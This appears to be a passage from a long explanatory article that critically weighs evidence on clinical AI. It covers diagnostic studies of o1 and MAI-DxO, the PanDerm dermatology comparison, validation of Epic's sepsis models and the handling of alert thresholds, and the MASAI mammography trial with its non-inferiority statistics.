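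The two physicians were internal medicine specialists, so they are a good comparison at admission but a less natural one at triage, which nurses and emergency doctors handle. They also worked from the notes alone, without seeing the patient. At the later stages, the notes included the treating doctors' reasoning and, at admission, their assessment and plan. So some of the improvement over the three stages, for both the model and the physicians, probably came from reading what another doctor had already concluded.

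The results support a narrow version of the claim that AI outperforms doctors. Given written notes on a patient ill enough to be admitted, o1 identified the illness at least as often as senior internists, and more often when the notes were short. Brodeur and colleagues describe the emergency experiment as a proof of concept, because emergency decisions often concern whom to treat first, what to do immediately and where to send patients next, rather than the exact diagnosis. The model also received only text, including imaging reports but no images. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain objected that nobody had analysed which patients the model got wrong. Its errors could be concentrated among elderly people or people who don't speak English, and its average accuracy would not show this.

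The preprint's broader claim of "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment" was too strong. The emergency study was one of six experiments, and not all the others showed a clear lead over doctors. On six written diagnostic cases, an earlier version, o1-preview, had a median score of 97%, against 74% for physicians with conventional resources, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.055). On 20 teaching cases, o1-preview received 78 perfect scores out of 80 for setting out its reasoning, against 28 for attending physicians. But it was not significantly better than the attending physicians or the trainees at listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss.

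### Microsoft's simulated patients

Microsoft published its own study in Science on 22 October 2026 and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system, Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), runs on top of an existing language model. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), most medical AI looks at all the symptoms and test results at once, whereas MAI-DxO decides step by step what to ask and which tests to order.

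An earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), explains the method in detail. In that version, a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and one checks the others' work. After each round, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

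The patients are simulated as well. The player, either a model or a human doctor, starts each case with two or three sentences about the patient. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and releases a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the player was pursuing the wrong diagnosis. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and marks it correct if the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

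Nori and colleagues had physicians check both models. The physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and found none that gave away the diagnosis. They also marked 112 final diagnoses themselves and disagreed with the marking model on five, mostly because they thought it was too strict.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports results from the 2026 study, which used 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and a second set of more typical emergency cases. On the difficult cases, MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians using textbooks and online references. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO reached it 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

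Access to references raised physicians' score on the difficult cases by 14 points, from 22%. The 2025 preprint, in which physicians averaged 20%, described its system as four times as accurate as doctors. When physicians could use references, the model was about 2.3 times as accurate on difficult cases and 1.7 times as accurate on typical emergency cases. The model's advantage shrinks as the comparison gets fairer and the cases more ordinary, but the remaining 33-point gap is still very large.

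The comparison's main weakness is the expertise of its clinicians. A hospital would normally send cases like these to specialists or a team from several departments, and the study included neither, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 points out in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). General physicians are a fair comparison for the emergency cases, but the 47-point gap on the journal's cases is weak evidence of how MAI-DxO would compare with a university hospital's experts. It is more relevant to places where a generalist is the only doctor a patient can see.

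The format also suits a language model. The gatekeeper answers promptly in clinical language and never forgets a symptom or misunderstands a question, so doctors gain nothing from being good at getting a clear story out of a frightened patient.

The model may also have been trained on some of the cases, since the journal had published them. The 2025 preprint held back the 56 newest cases to guard against this, but each newer language model has had more chance to train on them. Somewhat reassuringly, Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference between o1-preview's results on the same journal's cases from before and after the end of its training data (79.8% and 73.5%).

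MAI-DxO does better than the Boston study on the threshold check, because the player has to commit to a single diagnosis and the benchmark adds up the estimated cost of every test. A cheaper version got 81% of the difficult cases right at less than half the estimated cost of the comparison systems. These costs are simulated, so they don't show that any hospital has saved money. The study supports the claim that AI can gather information and diagnose better than an individual generalist using the same text interface.

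### Skin lesions and 652 physicians

A study in JAMA Dermatology by Julien Anriot, Luc Thomas and colleagues, summarised in Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), had by far the most clinicians. The researchers used 1,117 cases, each with ordinary photographs, magnified images and the patient's history, and asked for one of nine diagnoses. Each physician read 100 cases chosen at random, according to EMJ's *Experts Outperform AI in Real-World Skin Cancer Detection*. The AI systems were an older convolutional neural network and two versions of PanDerm, a recent general-purpose model for skin images.

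| Reader | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Dermatologists with more than 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with clinical photographs and patient data | 66.3% |
| All 652 physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with less than a year's experience | 59.1% |
| Older neural network | 56.7% |

The image-only PanDerm did about as well as dermatologists with three to ten years' experience. EMJ reports 68.2% for physicians with under three years' experience, but that figure probably excludes beginners, because the average for all 652 was lower.

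The study's best feature is that it breaks the results down by experience. The model is better than a beginner, level with a mid-career dermatologist and slightly behind an expert. A single figure for "doctors" would have hidden most of what the researchers found, and a vendor could have used the 65.9% average to advertise that AI beats dermatologists.

The other checks are more mixed. The physicians had at least as much information as the AI, but PanDerm performed worse when given the extra information. Anriot and colleagues attribute part of this to clinical photographs that were more complex than those in its training data. They deliberately included rare and atypical tumours, so the set is probably harder than an ordinary clinic's. Most of the readers were French and most of the patients had European ancestry, with few cases on darker skin. A dermatologist might also touch a doubtful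 mole or look at it again in three months, which a photograph doesn't allow.

The ranking changed when the task was only to separate malignant lesions from benign ones. The image-only PanDerm had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the physicians. PanDerm's specificity was 94%, which implies a sensitivity of about 70%, so it missed about three in ten malignant lesions. The physicians missed fewer, but their balanced accuracy implies that they wrongly suspected more than four in ten benign lesions.

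The study supports the claims that AI is better than inexperienced doctors at naming a skin lesion and raises fewer false alarms than doctors in general, but not the claim that AI finds more skin cancers. Whether the model's 0.82 is better than the physicians' 0.65 depends on how many benign lesions a doctor should be willing to remove to catch one more cancer.

### What a false alarm costs

Net benefit is a measure that includes this trade-off. It counts the ill patients a reader correctly flags and subtracts the false alarms, after scaling them down according to how much less a false alarm matters than a missed case:

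Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1−t)

Here n is the number of patients, TP the number of true alarms, FP the number of false alarms, and t the probability of illness at which a doctor would just be willing to act. If t is 10%, the doctor accepts nine false alarms for every ill patient found, so each false alarm counts as a ninth of a true one. If t is 20%, the doctor accepts only four, so each counts as a quarter. The ovarian cancer example used the same reasoning.

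Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. A clinician has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a model has 90% sensitivity and 88% specificity.

| | Ill patients found | False alarms | Net benefit at t = 10% | Net benefit at t = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 80 | 45 | 0.075 | 0.069 |
| Model | 90 | 108 | 0.078 | 0.063 |

At the 10% threshold, the model's net benefit is 90/1,000 − (108/1,000) × (1/9) = 0.078. Its lead of 0.003 over the clinician is equivalent to finding three more ill patients per 1,000 with no more false alarms. At the 20% threshold, the clinician leads by about twice as much, although only the threshold differs between the two columns.

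Compared with the clinician, the model finds 10 more ill patients and raises 63 more false alarms, or 6.3 for each extra patient. It is the better choice for anyone who would accept that ratio, that is, for any t below about 14%. Most doctors would probably accept it if a false alarm led to a quick blood test, but many would not if it led to surgery. The clinicians who suggested thresholds for the ovarian model chose values on both sides of 14%, so they would disagree about whether the model or the clinician is better.

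The share of ill patients can also change which one scores higher. If 500 of the 1,000 patients were ill, as in many test sets, the model would find 50 more of them than the clinician, with only 35 extra false alarms, and would score higher at the 20% threshold too (0.435 against 0.394). If only 20 were ill, the model would find two more, with about 69 extra false alarms, and the clinician would score higher at both thresholds. A study in which half the patients are ill can therefore favour a sensitive model that would be a poor choice in a clinic where few people have the disease.

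This choice is implicit in simpler measures. In the example, the clinician has the higher plain accuracy, 93.5% to 88.2%, but the model has the higher balanced accuracy, 89% to 87.5%. Balanced accuracy always ranks two readers in the same order as net benefit does when t equals the share of patients who are ill. So in the dermatology study, PanDerm's lead on balanced accuracy applies to a doctor whose t matches the share of malignant lesions in the test set. A doctor who worries more about missed cancers might prefer the physicians.

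### Newer models and poor baselines

These weaknesses don't justify dismissing the three studies. Models improve quickly and studies take time, so published results usually describe an old model. When the Boston study appeared, o1 was nearly 17 months old, and stronger models have since replaced it. On Microsoft's difficult cases, the 2025 preprint reported accuracy of 49.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78.6% for the later o3, both without the panel of simulated doctors. According to IT之家, the 2026 paper's data show that much of the improvement came from better underlying models, of which GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. A current model would probably beat o1's 67% at triage, and the expert dermatologists' two-point lead over PanDerm may not last long.

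The doctors' scores matter just as much. General physicians with references got fewer than half of the typical emergency cases right, and doctors new to dermatology misidentified four lesions in ten. Many patients never see an expert with more than ten years' experience, so an AI that only matches a mid-career specialist could be a large improvement for them. The physicians in these studies may have done better than they would at the end of a night shift, but they may also have tried less hard because no patient's health depended on their answers. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

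None of the three studies measured a deployed system, and using a stronger model wouldn't change that. Every answer went to a grader instead of to someone treating a patient. The studies therefore can't show whether a busy doctor would read the model's suggestion, believe it when it was right or reject it when it was wrong, or how long that would take. A trial in Kenya was a different kind of study, because it tested a language model alongside working clinicians.

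Microsoft's next study is planned to be closer to practice, with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess talking to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently. EconoTimes reports no start date. Real patients would replace the gatekeeper and its tidy answers. But the study would compare the system's assessments with the physicians', so even if MAI-DxO's were clearly better, it would not show that patients did better because of the system.

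## Testing a model in the hospital that will use it

A hospital choosing a model needs to know how it will perform on its own patients. Studies done elsewhere can't settle this, because a hospital's records reflect its own staff's habits of ordering tests and recording results. Sepsis models are a good example of local testing because they are probably the most widely installed risk models in medicine and several hospitals have published their results.

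In a thorough test, the hospital runs the model on current patients without showing staff its output, chooses an alert threshold from the results, counts the alerts staff would get at that threshold, and checks whether they would arrive before clinicians noticed the problem themselves. However, US health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them internally, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

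### Epic's first model

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about the patient, including whether the patient was receiving antibiotics. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital tested Epic's sepsis model on almost 40,000 stays from 2018 and 2019 and measured an AUC of 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) attributes the gap between this result and Epic's to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and had dated onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of US health agencies and discounted alerts that came after a clinician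 had already acted. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to a hospital or its patients.

At a score of 6, the threshold Michigan used, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). It still raised an alert on nearly one patient in five. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight people to find one case.

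Dating sepsis from the clinician's intervention also gives a model credit for detecting that a doctor has ordered a blood culture. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of version 1's accuracy depended on scores from after that point. They evaluated the model three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time discarding more of the later scores.

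| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay, including after sepsis began | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the first order for sepsis tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model ranked patients no better than chance in the last row. That row matters most to a clinician, because in 85% of the sepsis cases someone had ordered a lactate test, blood cultures, antibiotics or fluids before the patient formally met the sepsis criteria.

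The reliance of Epic's model on doctors' actions probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Early scores also use less information, and early sepsis is hard to detect. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell by 0.15. A rough guess is that the difficulty of the task caused more than half of Epic's drop between the last two rows, and version 1's reliance on what clinicians had already done caused the rest.

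Michigan's result fits a broader pattern. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a 2026 meta-analysis by researchers at Northwell Health, who pooled 22 outside evaluations of Epic's prediction tools at 34 sites. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts unplanned transfers to intensive care and deaths on the ward, scored highest, at 0.79. For the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models, the pooled result fell below the range Epic had reported.

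Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models, and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients. That is a fair objection to using 0.65 to judge the current model. But in August 2025, the month the meta-analysis stopped collecting studies, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations were still running version 1 and 95 were running version 2.

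### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits) at four US health systems that had each retrained it. One was MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland that treats many patients who can't pay. Another was Emory, which contributed six academic and community hospitals in the Atlanta area. The other two were single large academic centres.

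| Site | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score giving 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV per patient | PPV per prediction, next four hours | Median lead over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% | 2% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% | 2% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% | 4% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% | 2% | 3.2 hours |

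Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site and every threshold. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four sites, so a hospital that rejected it based only on Michigan's 2021 figure might have made the same mistake as one that bought it based on Epic's.

The sites depended on sepsis alerts for patient care, so version 2 raised live alerts while version 1 ran in the background. The study used the Sepsis-3 definition, which depends on clinicians' orders, so an alert that prompted those orders helped create the case it was then credited with predicting. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis had not changed from earlier years, which suggests that the effect was small. The silent run at Mass General Brigham avoided this problem. Dutta and colleagues had trained the model there on about 250,000 earlier encounters, and they checked 35 records by hand to make sure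 their computer queries were finding real sepsis.

The model did best where most sepsis began before the patient reached a ward. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within one health system. The AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is ill, so the patients at highest risk are harder to pick out.

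It isn't clear how much the local retraining helped, because Wong and colleagues had no version without it for comparison. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run of the standard version at Tufts Medicine, three hospitals in the Boston area. Its AUROC was 0.86, within the range for the retrained versions.

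### Choosing the threshold

Epic's sepsis model scores patients from 0 to 100. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. The scores aren't probabilities, and the same score means something different at each site. Michigan would have caught well under 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory's staff would have received far too many alerts with Michigan's. Epic suggests starting at 25 and adjusting after a local test. At Tufts, 25 happened to give a sensitivity of 62%.

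The same threshold can also perform very differently across patient groups within a hospital. At Tufts, a threshold of 25 caught 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69, but it also flagged about a third of the patients in that age group who didn't have sepsis. Among patients under 34, it caught 35% of cases and flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all patients and 18 for those admitted through the emergency department.

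The 60% in the table is only a common yardstick for comparing sites. At that rate, among 1,000 encounters at Michigan, about 41 of which involve sepsis, the model would flag about 25 of the sepsis cases before the sepsis begins. Staff would have to find the other 16 without it. The model would also wrongly flag 17% of the other 959, or about 163 people, so staff would assess 188 patients to find 25 with sepsis. At MetroHealth, about 18 of 1,000 encounters involve sepsis, and the model would flag 11 of them and raise about 40 false alarms.

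Epic advises hospitals to ignore the scores in a patient's first hour until a blood count is back, so the study excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. At Michigan, that was 30% of all sepsis cases. If the excluded patients count as missed, the model flagged about 42% of the hospital's sepsis cases, not 60%. Many of them were probably so ill on arrival that staff would have noticed without a model, but hospitals should know that the alert doesn't cover every sepsis patient.

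Dutta and colleagues calculated the net benefit of version 2 and found a gain only at low thresholds, which suit responses that do little harm to a patient without sepsis, such as repeating vital signs. The PPV did not exceed 50% at any score.

### Counting the alerts

Over the 120 days covered by Michigan's 32,642 encounters, the model would have flagged about 51 new patients a day at the 60% threshold, of whom about seven went on to have sepsis. A hospital can plan staffing around the daily number of flagged patients, which it can't get from a PPV alone.

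Counting by patient is also lenient, because each patient can be flagged only once. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the median Michigan patient had 93 of them. Wong and colleagues therefore also checked whether sepsis followed each score within four hours. By this measure the PPV was only 2% to 4%, and finding one case took between 24 alerts (Emory) and 69 (Michigan). Extending the window to the rest of the stay cut this to between four and eight alerts. The alerts are therefore much more reliable as a sign that a patient may develop sepsis at some point during the stay than as a signal to act immediately, and Wong and colleagues suggest using them to put patients on a watchlist.

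Counting every score is too harsh a test if the hospital mutes repeated alerts, as many do, because a nurse may then get one alert rather than a dozen for a patient whose score stays high all afternoon. But muting can also make the alerts less accurate. Tuttle and colleagues checked the Tufts scores every hour against what happened in the next eight hours, and found an average AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

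Timing explains this result. Alerts at Tufts were most common in the first two hours of a stay, and 72% of sepsis cases began within the first 12. An early false alarm could therefore silence the system when a true one was most likely. The 0.62 isn't directly comparable with the figures from the other sites, because Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate results for each hour of the stay. Even so, a hospital that plans to mute alerts should include the muting rule in its silent run.

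Some teams have made alerts much rarer. COMPOSER, a deep-learning model from the University of California San Diego, labels a patient "indeterminate" instead of raising an alert when the patient is unlike anyone in its training data. In the university's two emergency departments, it raised about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024). Nurses closed only about 6% of them without giving a response. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version in which a language model reviews patients with scores in an uncertain range and weighs sepsis against conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure or a blood clot in the lung.

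### What the clinicians already knew

Version 2 passed the test that version 1 failed. When Wong and colleagues discarded every score recorded after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. For patients it correctly flagged, the alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order.

The longest lead time was at Michigan, where the model was least accurate. Michigan's patients developed sepsis later, a median of 8.7 hours after arrival compared with 3.7 at Emory, which left more time for an early flag. Michigan also had the lowest threshold, and a model that flags many people will flag some of them early. The lead time excludes the 40% of cases that the model missed.

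A doctor alerted several hours early may not act several hours sooner. At 13% PPV, a doctor who treated every flagged patient immediately would be wrong about seven times in eight. The sensible response is therefore to examine the patient and perhaps order a blood test, but an examination that early may find nothing.

### How many patients a test needs

A local test is only as good as the number of true cases in it. To estimate a sensitivity Se to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs roughly

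n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / d²

patients who have the condition. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138. Dividing by the prevalence gives the number of encounters. At 3.3%, the share with sepsis across the four health systems, 138 cases take about 4,200 encounters. At 0.6%, roughly the rate of cancer in a mammography programme, they take about 23,000.

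| Expected sensitivity | True cases needed | Encounters at 3.3% prevalence | Encounters at 0.6% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 138 | about 4,200 | about 23,000 |
| 60% | 369 | about 11,200 | about 61,500 |

Measuring a sensitivity near 60% takes 369 cases, compared with 138 to measure one near 90% with the same precision, because it is harder to predict whether the model will catch any given case. Michigan saw about 11 sepsis cases a day and would reach 369 in about a month. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system had 102 cases between them in five and a half months, so even pooling their data, they would need about seven months to reach 138 cases and 20 months to reach 369. If a pilot with 30 cases measured a sensitivity of 90%, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way, too wide to distinguish an excellent model from a mediocre one.

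The formula also assumes that the hospital wants one figure for all patients. Testing whether the model works for patients under 34 requires enough cases in that group, and Tufts had only 54 such cases among nearly 32,000 stays. Small hospitals could reasonably pool their tests with similar neighbours, but they would probably need to choose those neighbours carefully, because thresholds varied across the four health systems.

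### Whether the alerts save lives

Some sepsis models have performed well outside the health system that developed them. Sepsis Watch was developed at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 past encounters in emergency departments at four sites of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. That range is far narrower than version 2's, although version 2 also does best in emergency departments. Most alerts would probably still be false, because the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity, was between 0.18 and 0.25.

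A hospital can't assume that another model will perform as well. In *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) pooled 34 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.913, but calculated that a comparable model in a new setting could score anywhere from 0.66 to 0.98. Some of the researchers work for AITRICS, a company that sells medical AI, so they had no obvious reason to understate the average.

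Two widely cited studies report fewer deaths. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* says the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals. A 2022 analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed had lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays than the others.

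The study did not randomize how quickly clinicians confirmed alerts, however. They may confirm alerts faster for patients with textbook infections, who are also easier to treat, than for patients with several illnesses at once. Statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that appear in the records. The study is decent evidence that a prompt response to an alert is associated with better outcomes, but weaker evidence that installing TREWS lowers mortality.

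In a before-and-after study of 6,217 patients with sepsis, Boussina and colleagues compared the 705 days before they switched on COMPOSER's alerts with the 145 days after. They reported that mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower with the alerts on, equivalent to 22 fewer deaths. They also reported that 53% of patients received the full recommended set of sepsis treatments and tests, compared with an expected 48%.

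The 1.9-point reduction in mortality is the difference between the observed rate and a predicted one. Mortality fell by 0.8 points, from 10.3% before the alerts to 9.5% after, but a statistical model estimated that it would have risen to 11.4% without COMPOSER. The improvement was significant at only one of the two hospitals, and the follow-up lasted only five months.

The death rate is also hard to interpret because sepsis cases rose from about 7.2 a day to 7.9, while deaths among them stayed at about three every four days. The alerts may have led staff to order cultures and antibiotics for milder cases, which would then count as sepsis and lower the death rate without saving anyone. However, the alerts ran from December to April, when infections are common, and the patients were about as ill at the onset of sepsis as those in the earlier period. The alerts may well have saved lives, but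 a study without a comparison group from the same months can't settle the question.

Randomised trials of AI sepsis alerts have mostly been small and have mostly measured how quickly patients got antibiotics. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, but the median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46. In a single emergency department elsewhere, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time from 3.0 hours to 2.3 among 598 patients with sepsis. Patients in the alert group also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients.

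The second of those trials used version 1 of Epic's model. At Michigan, that model did no better than chance on predictions made before doctors acted, but it was apparently still useful in an emergency department where each alert also went to a pharmacist who could get the drug ready. The pharmacist may have mattered more than the model, and a test of the model's accuracy alone would have missed that.

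The evidence on deaths is more limited. An early trial of a machine-learning alert found lower mortality but had only 142 patients. Lee and colleagues report that a later Swedish trial of another model, NAVOY Sepsis, in intensive care did not show a consistent mortality benefit.

The largest randomised test did not use machine learning. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* describes a trial of a sepsis alert on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals from 2019 to 2021. The alert fired when a patient had at least two of three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. It ran silently on every ward at first, and every two months the researchers made it visible on five more wards, chosen in random order. They could therefore compare each ward before and after the alert became visible, and the staggered start helped to separate the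 alert's effect from other changes during the trial.

About 60,000 adults took part, according to NEJM Journal Watch, and the alerts went to both the nurse and the physician, whom the hospitals had trained to respond. The trial found a small reduction in deaths. Critical Care Reviews argues that even a small reduction can matter across a whole hospital system, but hospitals have to weigh it against false alarms and the harm from unnecessary antibiotics. For a hospital considering a commercial model, the trial suggests adding the three-sign rule to the silent run. The rule takes very little computing, so the hospital can score the same patients with both and see how many extra cases the model finds, and how much earlier.

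## Testing AI in a whole screening programme: mammography

Breast screening provides the strongest evidence for the gains promised for clinical AI, and much better evidence than sepsis alerts do. In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), radiologists working with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, with a similar rate of false alarms and 44% fewer readings.

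AI is unusually easy to test in mammography screening. A biopsy settles whether a suspicious spot is cancer, regardless of whether a radiologist or an AI system flagged it. Clinics take the same standard views of each breast. National programmes screen enough women to find many cancers, even at about five per 1,000 women screened. Researchers can use cancer registries to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. The task therefore meets nearly all the conditions for a reliable model, though feedback on errors is slow.

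European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one extra cancer for about every 2,300 second readings, so software that could identify the mammograms that need a second reader would save a lot of work.

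### How MASAI worked

Women at four sites in south-west Sweden had their mammograms as usual. The image archive then randomly assigned each mammogram to one of two groups, and neither the women nor the radiographers knew which.

In the comparison group, two breast radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The second could see the first one's assessment, as is local practice.

In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10, on a scale that puts roughly a tenth of mammograms at each level. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists looked at only after reading the images without the marks. The riskiest 1% had an extra flag, and radiologists were told to recall those women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious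 false alarm. In both groups, doubtful cases could go to a meeting of two radiologists, and a person always decided whether to recall.

The sorting worked well. Lång and colleagues analysed the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| AI score | Women | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers found | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
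| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

(The software failed to score the other 306 mammograms.) The table includes only cancers that someone found. If the AI gave a tumour a low score and the single radiologist also missed it, the tumour would show up only later, as an interval cancer.

The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the risk score as they read. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk mammograms and look harder at high-risk ones. MASAI therefore tested scores, marks, instructions and fewer readers as a package, and it can't show which part helped most.

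### Why the trial tested for non-inferiority

Sending nine in ten mammograms to a single radiologist could have made screening worse, so the trial used a non-inferiority design. Its main aim was to rule out serious harm, and showing an improvement was secondary.

Before a non-inferiority trial starts, the researchers choose a margin, which is the largest worsening they would accept in return for the new method's other benefits. Afterwards they calculate a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. If even the worst effect in that range is within the margin, the new method is non-inferior. Finding no significant difference in an ordinary trial doesn't establish this, because a small enough trial can miss even a large difference.

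MASAI's margin allowed up to 20% more interval cancers than with two radiologists, or about 19 extra in a group of 53,000 women. The researchers chose it by weighing interval cancers against the radiologists' workload, so it reflects a judgement about how many extra interval cancers are acceptable in return for less work.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomised 105,934 women, and the analysis included 105,915 of them. The figures for readings and detected cancers come from an earlier analysis, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

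| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading was 0.88 times the rate with standard reading, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading narrowly passed the non-inferiority test, because the upper end of the interval was below the margin of 1.20. It would have failed with a margin of 1.10.

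The 44% cut in workload is a cut in the number of readings, and nobody timed the radiologists. Lång and colleagues estimated from the interim figures that the AI had saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work, assuming that radiologists read 50 mammograms an hour in both groups.

### The 12% reduction

A ratio of 0.88 means 12% fewer interval cancers, and many reports presented this as an established effect of the AI. AusDoc ran the headline *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gave the 12% without a confidence interval. An outside radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called it a clinically relevant improvement.

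The trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so it includes no effect. The p-value was 0.41, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women, with a confidence interval from 70 fewer to 28 more.

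Some outlets, such as HealthDay (2026), correctly reported only that the interval cancer rate was non-inferior. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) listed the reduction among its key points, although it also quoted Gommers and colleagues as saying that the study "was not powered to show superiority".
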